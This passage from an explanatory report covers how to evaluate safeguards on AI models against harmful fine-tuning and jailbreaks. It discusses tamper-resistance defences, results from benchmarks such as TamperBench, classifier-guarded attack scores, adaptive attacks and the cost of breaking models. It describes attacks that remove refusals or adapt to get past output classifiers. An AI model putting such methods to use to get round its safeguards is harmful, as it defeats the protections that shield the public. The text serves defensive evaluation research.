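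This is an example of an adaptive attack, and it shows why a short investigation can be more informative than a long list of attacks. If a recipe fails for one particular reason, variations of it will mostly fail too. When a defence holds, a researcher can plot the training error for the successful and failed runs and design the next test around the difference.

### Whether the knowledge is gone

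A refusal test is unsuitable for evaluating a safeguard that removes knowledge. A model whose knowledge of a dangerous subject has been removed may still answer every question about it, fluently but wrongly. StrongREJECT would score those answers highly because it does not check whether they are true. The safeguard would then seem to have failed, even though an attacker had gained nothing. A test with known correct answers, such as WMDP, avoids this problem.

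WMDP measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Its questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, on the assumption that a model without this expert knowledge will also lack the dangerous knowledge. A score near 25% is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the knowledge, have it but fail to show it in this format, or be too damaged to answer anything.

Even without an attack, the first public version of TAR's biosecurity model showed much of the knowledge it was supposed to have lost. It scored 24.0% on WMDP's biosecurity questions in the standard format, but 39.8% when only the marker that normally opens a text was added. Accuracy was above 45% when Qi, Wei and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o identify the chosen option from the full written answer.

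TAR's developers had meanwhile found that the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities included biology texts by mistake. They released a second version trained without those texts, and its results stayed between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats that Qi, Wei and colleagues scored in the standard way. The problem with prompt formats was therefore limited to the first version. The runs with different seeds used the second version, so the weakness they revealed remained.

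A stricter check is to train the model on unrelated material. If the knowledge is gone, this training can't restore it, because the data doesn't contain it. When Qi, Wei and colleagues trained TAR's second version only on text that its developers had chosen as safe to retain, its WMDP accuracy largely returned. Similarly, training a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Both defences seem to have made information harder to reach without removing it.

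Filtering the pretraining data is a more direct way to keep knowledge out of a model, because the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* used this approach for biological threats. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject, which takes suitable texts as well as computing power. The number of fine-tuning steps therefore doesn't adequately describe the attack, and researchers should also report how much relevant text it used.

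*Deep Ignorance* also found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt included it. A closed-book test like WMDP measures only the knowledge in the model's weights. If the threat model includes an attacker with a search engine or a collection of papers, the researcher also needs a test that gives the model access to those sources.

### Damage that the original tests missed

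A defence can lower an attack's score by damaging the model, so the hardened model needs broad testing before anyone attacks it. Qi, Wei and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on both versions of TAR's biosecurity model than its developers had. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Test | Ordinary model | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
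| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
| Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench | 22.2 | 58.3 | 32.2 |
| Harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.3 | 29.9 | 18.8 |

MMLU, the test that TAR's developers relied on, shows the least damage to the model's abilities. It is multiple-choice, and the score depends only on which of four letters the model gives the highest probability, so a model can do reasonably well without being able to write a sentence. Mathematics and programming tests require written answers, and on these TAR's models often produced gibberish.

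The second version was also worse at harmless biology. It often gave nonsensical answers to basic questions such as "What is microbiology?" Qi, Wei and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. Perplexity was 3.8 for the ordinary model's answers, 5.0 for the first version's and 16.4 for the second's. The change that made the second version's WMDP score more stable came with a much greater loss of ability in ordinary biology.

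Finally, both versions gave harmful answers on topics other than biosecurity more often than the ordinary model did. TAR may have weakened the refusals that Llama already had, much as ordinary fine-tuning can. Testing only biosecurity would have made the hardened model look safer than the ordinary one.

### The hardened models in TamperBench

Those replications examined two defences closely. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tested more defences and searched for attack settings separately for each hardened model. They started with five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that the defences' developers had released.

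Most of the five safeguarded models scored about as high on StrongREJECT after an attack as the ordinary model. CRL, a method that groups a model's internal representations of harmful requests together, lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26 when the attack used ordinary training data. Under malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

TAR was the exception, with a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the ordinary model and about 0.10 for guessing. Part of the loss was due to format, because 22% of the model's responses did not give the letter the question asked for. When another language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose only to 0.24, so most of the loss was due to wrong answers.

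This damage complicates the comparison because TamperBench sets its limit on lost ability relative to each model's starting point. An attack must leave the ordinary model with an MMLU-Pro score of at least about 0.41, but the TAR model with only about 0.16. The limit therefore covers damage done by the attack but not damage already done by the defence. A researcher can also report a second result that applies the ordinary model's limit to both models. This would show whether an attacker who starts from the TAR model can produce a harmful model about as capable as the ordinary one.

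TAR's lower score is due partly to refusals, not only to damage. After malicious attacks, the TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the ordinary model. Since a refusal scores zero, the TAR model's average score was at most 0.62, at least 0.23 below the ordinary model's. The benefit is therefore about twice as large on average as in the worst case. An attacker would need to search harder for an attack that worked fairly well, but would still find one.

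The choice of judge also affects these conclusions. With StrongREJECT's small trained model as the judge, CRL's average under malicious attacks was 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the ordinary model. With the rubric, there was no difference. A benefit of 0.06 that appears with only one of two reasonable judges is weak evidence that CRL works as a defence.

### Defences rebuilt from their papers

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied each to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used the settings recommended in the original papers, with a few exceptions.

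On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the seven defences, including Booster and CRL, ended within 0.04 of the undefended model's average harmfulness under malicious attacks. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, yet average harmfulness after malicious attacks was still at least 0.70.

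A rebuilt defence may fail because the method is weak or because it was rebuilt incorrectly. The best way to guard against the second possibility is to reproduce a success first. Hossain and colleagues did this for Booster, which lowered the score after an attack from 0.18 to 0.03 in a milder test on Llama-2-7B. Booster's failure in the main experiment is therefore unlikely to be due to a simple programming error. They found no benefit from another defence, RSN-Tune, even with the original developers' code, so they had no success to reproduce.

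A further control can show whether a defence or the training that comes with it damaged the model. CTRL rewrites training data with the aim of making the model safer, then trains the model on it. The MMLU-Pro score collapsed after this training, but it also collapsed when Hossain and colleagues trained a model on the same kinds of data without the rewriting. The rewriting was therefore probably not the cause, and different data or settings might have avoided the damage.

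### Strong and weakened attacks

Several of these defences come from papers that assumed a less determined attacker. To see whether the defences worked under those conditions, Hossain and colleagues weakened one attack, limiting it to 64 training steps and a dataset that was only 2% harmful. The strong version could use up to 1,024 steps and trained only on harmful data.

They tested Booster and a variant of TAR on the three models in three stages:

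1. They searched for the best settings for the weakened attack on each undefended model.
2. They held that attack fixed and searched for the defence settings that did most to lower its score.
3. They searched again for the best settings of both the weakened and the strong attack, this time on the hardened models.

The last stage keeps the comparison fair. Without it, a defence could do well just because of a quirk in the one attack it was tuned against.

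Against the weakened attack, tuned Booster cut the StrongREJECT score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, the best result reported. On Llama-3-8B, Booster cut the score only from 0.56 to 0.41, and the TAR variant cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuning also reduced the damage to the model in five of six cases. For example, Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.14 with its default settings and by 0.08 after tuning.

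Against the strong attack, every hardened model scored 0.82 or more, whether or not the researchers had tuned the defence.

The result against the strong attack is the relevant one for a company about to publish a model's weights, because an attacker who has the weights faces neither of the weakened attack's limits. A defence that fails at 0.82 offers that company little protection, however well it did against the weakened attack.

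The result for the weakened attack matters more to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company can limit the number of steps and screen the data, which restricts attackers to roughly that kind of attack. Hardened weights could then resist some of the harmful data that the filter misses. But the evidence comes from one kind of attack on three models, and Booster's benefit ranged from very large on one model to modest on another. The provider would have to repeat the test on its own model, with attacks designed to pass its own filter.

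These two results don't show at what strength between the two attacks the protection stops working. They also don't show whether the number of steps or the share of harmful data matters more, because the weakened attack differs from the strong one in both. Testing several values of each while holding the other fixed would answer both questions and help a provider set its limits.

### Scoring the whole course of training

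Most evaluations test a model only before and after an attack, so two defences can receive the same score even if one failed almost immediately and the other lasted until near the end. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) avoid this in *TAMPERTEST* by testing the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack.

At each point they measure safety S as 1 minus the model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability C as its average accuracy on three general tests. They multiply the two, so a model scores well only if it is safe and useful at the same time. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under the resulting curve. Divided by the length T of the attack, it is:

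TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

The published formula leaves out the division by T, but the reported scores imply it.

Suppose two models undergo a 500-step attack. Both have a constant capability of 0.6, and their safety falls from 0.75 to 0.30 when the defence fails. If the first model's defence fails at step 400, its TRI is 0.6 × (400 × 0.75 + 100 × 0.30) / 500, or about 0.40. If the second model's defence fails at step 50, its TRI is about 0.21. A test at the end of the attack would give both models a score of 0.18.

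Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models, including three hardened versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Model | TRI |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, the highest of the eleven | 0.358 |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training (LAT) | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, not hardened | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with representation rerouting (RR) | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

LAT's lead over the undefended model is 0.005. Changing the number of examples per training step moved that model's score by 0.022, so neither LAT nor RR clearly differs from the undefended model. The undefended model is also a slightly later release of Llama than the one the defences started from. With only 100 questions per test, a single accuracy measurement has a margin of error of up to about 10 percentage points.

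TAR's low score is a clearer result. Averaged over the attacks, its safety was 0.917 and its capability 0.144. A safety score of 0.917 means that the model answered only about 8% of the WMDP questions correctly, whereas a model that lacked the knowledge and guessed would get about 25% right and have a safety score of 0.75. TAR's model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The measure counts those failures as extra safety, and the model would come first if safety were not multiplied by capability.

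The integral also depends on a model's initial scores, as well as its resistance. A model with no knowledge removed that scores 60% on general tests and 50% on WMDP throughout the attack has a TRI of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. An equally capable model with no knowledge of the subject before or after the attack would score 0.6 × 0.75, or 0.45. Most of the eleven models had no biosecurity knowledge removed, so one would expect their scores of about 0.3 without any resistance. The TRI is fairest for comparing a hardened model with the exact model it was made from.

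An attacker can also save the model at its most useful point instead of keeping the one from the last step. This matters because Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability sometimes recovered temporarily during an attack. For a worst-case claim, the number to report from the same measurements is the lowest safety score at any step where capability was still acceptable. The area under the curve better shows how long a defence lasted, and publishing the curve lets readers work out both.

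## Interpreting the difference between the two results

Researchers can reasonably compare an attack's scores with and without safeguards in several ways, and the choice may change which attack looks most serious. The invented results below are for three fine-tuning attacks on one model, with and without an output classifier. Each score is the share of 300 harmful requests that got a harmful answer, with one answer per request.

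| | Unguarded | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| **Attack B** | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| **Attack C** | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| **Untouched model** | 0.05 | 0.02 |

### Drop, share retained and excess

Three simple calculations compare the scores:

- drop = unguarded score − guarded score
- share retained = guarded score / unguarded score
- excess = attacked model's score − untouched model's score in the same condition

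| | Drop | Share retained | Excess, unguarded | Excess, guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack A** | 0.90 | 5% | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| **Attack B** | 0.20 | 67% | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| **Attack C** | 0.02 | 93% | 0.25 | 0.26 |

A has the highest unguarded score, B the highest guarded score, and C the highest share retained. The most relevant measure depends on the decision. A company about to publish the model's weights should worry most about A, because anyone who downloads the model can leave out the classifier. A provider that runs the classifier on every answer should worry most about B. The classifier's developers can learn most from C, because the classifier misses 93% of C's harmful answers.

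The drop is the share of requests on which the classifier stopped a harmful answer. It is a poor way to compare attacks because it can't exceed the unguarded score. Even a perfect classifier could reduce C's score by only 0.30.

The excess leaves out harmful answers that the model would have given without the attack. Behind the classifier, the model attacked with A gives 15 harmful answers and the untouched model gives 6. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about zero to 0.06, so A may have added almost nothing. C's excess is almost the same with and without the classifier, which suggests the classifier did little against the harm C added. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, reports a similar quantity for jailbreaks. Its "Resilience Gap" is the difference between a system's performance on a standard safety test and its performance under attack.

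The share retained is unreliable when the unguarded score is low. It can also exceed 100%, because some safeguards can raise the score, though an output classifier that only blocks answers can't. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested defences that act on the user's request before the model answers. In 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence, jailbreaks succeeded more often with the defence than without it. Four of the six models had refused all 100 attacks when undefended, so calculating their share retained would mean dividing by zero. The drop can still be calculated for these models, and it is negative when a defence raises the score.

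### When the order of the attacks changes

A leads B by 0.35 without the classifier and trails B by 0.35 with it. Each gap is about 11 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A researcher has to check both gaps before reporting a reversal, because a clear lead in one condition and a near-tie in the other would not show one.

Under the stage formula, B overtakes A if the classifier misses B's harmful answers more than about 1.6 times as often as A's (0.95 / 0.60). Here it misses them almost 13 times as often. If another classifier missed 40% of A's harmful answers and 50% of B's, the guarded scores would be 0.38 for A and 0.30 for B, and A would lead both with and without the classifier.

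The reversal shows that B's answers are better at getting past this classifier. It doesn't show that B is the stronger attack in general, because the order could change again with a different classifier, a data filter or another model. The same limit applies to the reversal published by Kazdan and colleagues, in which their new attack did no better than older ones without a guard but did better behind some safeguards.

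Extra safety training can also change how jailbreaks rank by success rate. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested three jailbreaks on the open-weight model Qwen3-4B and on a version with extra safety training. The table shows the share of requests on which each jailbreak succeeded within ten steps.

| Jailbreak | Qwen3-4B | With extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
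| PAIR, in which another model rewrites the request after each failure | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| JailBroken, which uses ready-made templates | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| GCG, which searches for text to add to the request | 0.36 | 0.67 |

PAIR did best on the ordinary model and JailBroken on the safety-trained one. GCG's success rate on the safety-trained model was 186% of its rate on the ordinary one. A researcher would therefore conclude that the extra training helped if they ran only PAIR, but that it backfired if they ran only GCG.

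### Scores near the top of the scale

Attack A scores 0.95 without the classifier, so a better attack could score only slightly higher. If a fourth attack also scored 0.95 without the classifier but 0.50 with it, it would look no more dangerous than A based on the unguarded scores alone.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found a complete tie of this kind on a model with no safety training, where all three jailbreaks succeeded on every request. But the jailbreaks needed different amounts of computing. To succeed on half of the requests, JailBroken needed 9.2 trillion operations, PAIR needed 11.2 trillion, and GCG needed 59.3 trillion, more than six times as many as JailBroken.

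The bottom of the scale causes a similar problem. If two classifiers both reduce A's score to 0.02, the same score as the untouched model, we can't tell from A which classifier is better. Testing them against B would be more informative.

### Who could respond to whom

The scores also depend on what the attacker and the defender knew when they made their choices. If the provider had trained its classifier on answers produced by A, the guarded score of 0.05 would show mainly that the classifier had learned to recognize A, and would be weak evidence about attacks outside its training data. To avoid this, researchers can choose the safeguard before they choose the attacks, or keep some attacks hidden from the safeguard's developers.

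Conversely, A may have scored poorly only because its designer didn't know about the classifier. Suppose the designer revises A, giving up some strength so that more answers get through, and the new version scores 0.80 unguarded and 0.45 guarded. It would then beat B in both conditions.

To measure how much the classifier hinders this attacker, a researcher should compare the attacker's best result without the classifier, 0.95, with its best result against it, 0.45. The attacker retains 47% of its original score. Dividing 0.45 by the new version's own score without the classifier gives 56%, which measures how well that version gets past the classifier but doesn't count the strength its designer gave up.

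Adapting an attack to a defence can greatly raise its success rate. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Success rates were mostly above 90%, although most of the defences had rates near zero in their original evaluations. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that defences that stopped most fixed prompt injections let through up to 50% of adapted ones. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), an adaptive jailbreak succeeded on 98% of requests without a defence, 97.9% with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and 93.4% with another defence. These attacks all worked through text, but hardened weights have also resisted a weakened fine-tuning attack and then failed against a strong one.

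Even an adapted attack gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. *The Attacker Moves Second* notes that skilled people routinely outperform existing automated attacks.

### Worst case or average

With the classifier, the mean score across the three invented attacks falls from 0.62 to 0.24. The worst case falls by 0.55, from 0.95 to 0.40. This is much less than the 0.90 drop for attack A, because an attacker who can choose will switch from A to B.

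The main argument for reporting the worst case is that adding weak attacks can't lower it. If a researcher added three near-copies of attack A to the table without changing the model or the classifier, the guarded mean would fall from 0.24 to 0.15, but the worst case would stay at 0.40.

The worst case tends to rise with the number of attacks tested, so it isn't comparable between a study of three attacks and a study of thirty. It is also the highest of several noisy scores, which biases it upward. And it assumes that the attacker knows which attack works best or has the resources to find out.

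An average is useful when it weights each attack by how often a provider faces it. If eight in ten attackers used A and one in ten used each of the other two, the average guarded score would be 0.11. Researchers rarely know these proportions, and an unweighted mean treats them as equal.

The mean and the worst case can even change in opposite directions. In the Qwen3-4B experiment, extra safety training lowered the worst case from 0.98 to 0.83 but raised the mean slightly, from 0.73 to 0.75. In other cases, they change in the same direction but by different amounts. Hossain and colleagues found that, after malicious fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B had a lower average StrongREJECT score than its base version, which lacks the later training (0.76 against 0.84), but its worst case was only slightly lower (0.85 against 0.89). An attacker might have to search a little longer, but would end up with a model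 almost as harmful.

The worst case is the better headline figure for a security claim, provided the full table accompanies it. Readers can then calculate an average using their own weights.

### Measuring the cost to the attacker

Neither summary shows how much effort an attack takes. An attacker with no limits may always succeed eventually, which would make the success rate useless for comparing defences. For this reason, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) tested a speech recognition system by reporting how much an attacker had to alter a recording to fool it, instead of a success rate. The median change was 41 units without the defence and 46 with it, on a scale of 65,536, so the defence added very little protection.

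For language models, *TRACE* (2026) divides the attacker's average spending per request by the success rate:

cost per success = average spending per request / success rate

It then divides the cost of a harmful answer with the defence by the cost without it. If the attacker spends the same amount per request in both conditions, this ratio is 1 divided by the share retained. In the invented table, the classifier makes a harmful answer 19 times as expensive with A, 1.5 times with B and 1.07 times with C.

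A fine-tuning attack also has a one-time training cost. Suppose training costs $100, each answer costs one cent, and every try has the same chance of success. With A, 1,000 harmful answers would cost about $111 without the classifier and $300 with it, while ten would cost about $100 and $102. The classifier would therefore add a lot to the bill of someone who wanted harmful answers in bulk, but would hardly hinder someone who needed only a few. If the provider closed the account after several blocked answers, even a few could become much more expensive.

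It is hard to estimate from published step counts how much training an attack needs to succeed. *Deep Ignorance* lists how many training steps earlier studies used against hardened models, but these figures are for the longest attack in each study, and some attacks may have succeeded much sooner. The studies also used different models and data.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a ranking of four leading models by the cost of breaking their safeguards. FAR.AI tested prompts, not fine-tuning, so its dollar figures don't apply to fine-tuning attacks, but the ranking is still a useful example of how to measure cost.

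For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues assembled 1,000 jailbreaks by combining known techniques at random, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. They tried each jailbreak on a few harmful requests in each of five fields, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and tested the promising ones on more requests. A jailbreak counted as "universal" if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in a field.

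| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A more detailed version of the estimate multiplies the price of one attempt by the number of jailbreaks an attacker tries before finding one that works, and by the number of attempts needed to test each jailbreak. It also allows for near-duplicates, since ten versions of one idea are less useful to an attacker than ten different ideas.

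The estimated cost of an attack depends heavily on assumptions about the attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in its weakest field, cyberattacks. The detailed estimate for the same field is $206 if the attacker screens jailbreaks cheaply before testing them fully, and $954 if the attacker skips the screening. Grok 4.5 was cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro under both detailed estimates in every field where the researchers found a universal jailbreak, so the ranking of the two models is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

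The figure for the two strongest models is a lower bound. After 1,000 randomly sampled jailbreaks fail, as many as about 0.3% of such jailbreaks could still work. The detailed estimate gives the same bound, $14,200, wherever the researchers found no working jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The estimate therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to break.

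Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's replies, which might find a jailbreak for less. But they assumed that the attacker already had FAR.AI's software, which would take time and skill to reproduce. A similar estimate for fine-tuning would have to include failed training runs, rejected jobs and the search for good settings.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, security company Gray Swan's public record of how AI models behave on safety tests, instead reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, this was 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be about 69% and 25%, respectively. A low success rate for one attempt therefore doesn't mean that an attack is expensive.

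### What the scores say about real harm

A harmful answer may be wrong or freely available elsewhere. Two studies from 2025 measured what a model could do once an attacker had removed its refusals, rather than only whether it refused.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define the safety gap as the difference in dangerous abilities between a released model and the same model without its safeguards. A direct test would need dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be risky to publish. They therefore multiply two safer measurements:

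effective dangerous capability = compliance with harmful requests × accuracy on related harmless questions

The table shows biology results for four Llama models before and after fine-tuning on a small harmful dataset. Accuracy is measured on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge that researchers also use to evaluate hardened models. The last two columns were calculated from the published compliance and accuracy.

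| Model size, in parameters | Compliance | Accuracy | Product | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The attack changed the models' willingness to help but not their knowledge. After the attack, the largest model was about twice as capable as the smallest, although the two had looked equally safe beforehand. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with size. The 70-billion-parameter model is an exception because it complied with 18% of the requests before the attack. This narrowed its gap but did not make it safer, so the product after the attack is a better guide to risk than the gap.

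The product also has weaknesses. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.25, so a fully compliant model with no knowledge would score 0.25 instead of zero. Like MMLU, WMDP can miss damage to written answers. Fine-tuning left the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at 0.73 but lowered the quality of its answers to harmless trivia questions from 0.93 to 0.70. The product would also be too high if a model knew less about the dangerous requests than about the harmless questions.

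Accounting for the models' ability could change the ranking of the invented attacks even without a classifier. If the model attacked with A answered 40% of such questions correctly and the model attacked with B answered 80%, the products without the classifier would be 0.38 for A and 0.48 for B.

In a worst-case test, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that people could already use. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a model like it from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought its refusal rate close to zero, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity.

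On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the attacked model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of this rise reflects willingness to answer rather than new knowledge. The attacked model still scored below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

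The original model never refused the cybersecurity test tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Comparing refusal rates before and after the attack therefore would not have measured this risk. Further training improved the model's performance at most slightly, and it solved none of the most realistic exercises without hints.

OpenAI found little added risk, even though its comparison probably overstated that risk by not giving the rival open models the same harmful training. However, the researchers' attack may have been weaker than the worst case, because their specialized data was limited and their tools were fairly simple. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI adopted some of them but did not adopt three that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

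Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level. They therefore recommend considering a model's absolute risk as well as how much risk it adds over existing models.

Industry groups are also considering measures other than success rates. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, had proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they give an attacker, their scope and how easy they are to use. Fine-tuning attacks could be rated similarly, but the invented table contains none of the information needed to do so.

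### Sentences the table can support

If the researcher chose the classifier before the attacks, did not adapt the attacks to it, and used a judge that was equally accurate in both conditions, the table would support the sentences on the left but not those in the middle.

| Supported | Not supported | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Without the classifier, A had the highest success rate of the three attacks." | "A is the strongest attack." | The order changes with the classifier, and the researcher tested only three attacks. |
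| "With this classifier, B had the highest success rate, 0.40." | "B is the best attack against protected models." | Another safeguard could produce a different order. |
| "The classifier stopped 95% of A's harmful answers, 33% of B's and 7% of C's." | "The classifier stops 95% of harmful answers." | The share depends on the attack. |
| "The highest success rate among these attacks fell from 0.95 to 0.40." | "Attackers can succeed on at most 40% of requests." | An adapted attack or repeated tries could do better. |
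| "C retained 93% of its unguarded score." | "C is the most dangerous attack behind the classifier." | B produced more harmful answers in both conditions. |
| "Behind the classifier, the success rate was 0.05 after attack A and 0.02 for the untouched model." | "The classifier makes A harmless." | A may still have added some harmful answers, and the classifier does not change the attacked model. |
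| "The classifier reduced the number of harmful answers from all three attacks." | "The classifier reduced real-world harm by the same proportion." | The researcher did not measure whether the answers were correct, new or useful to an attacker. |
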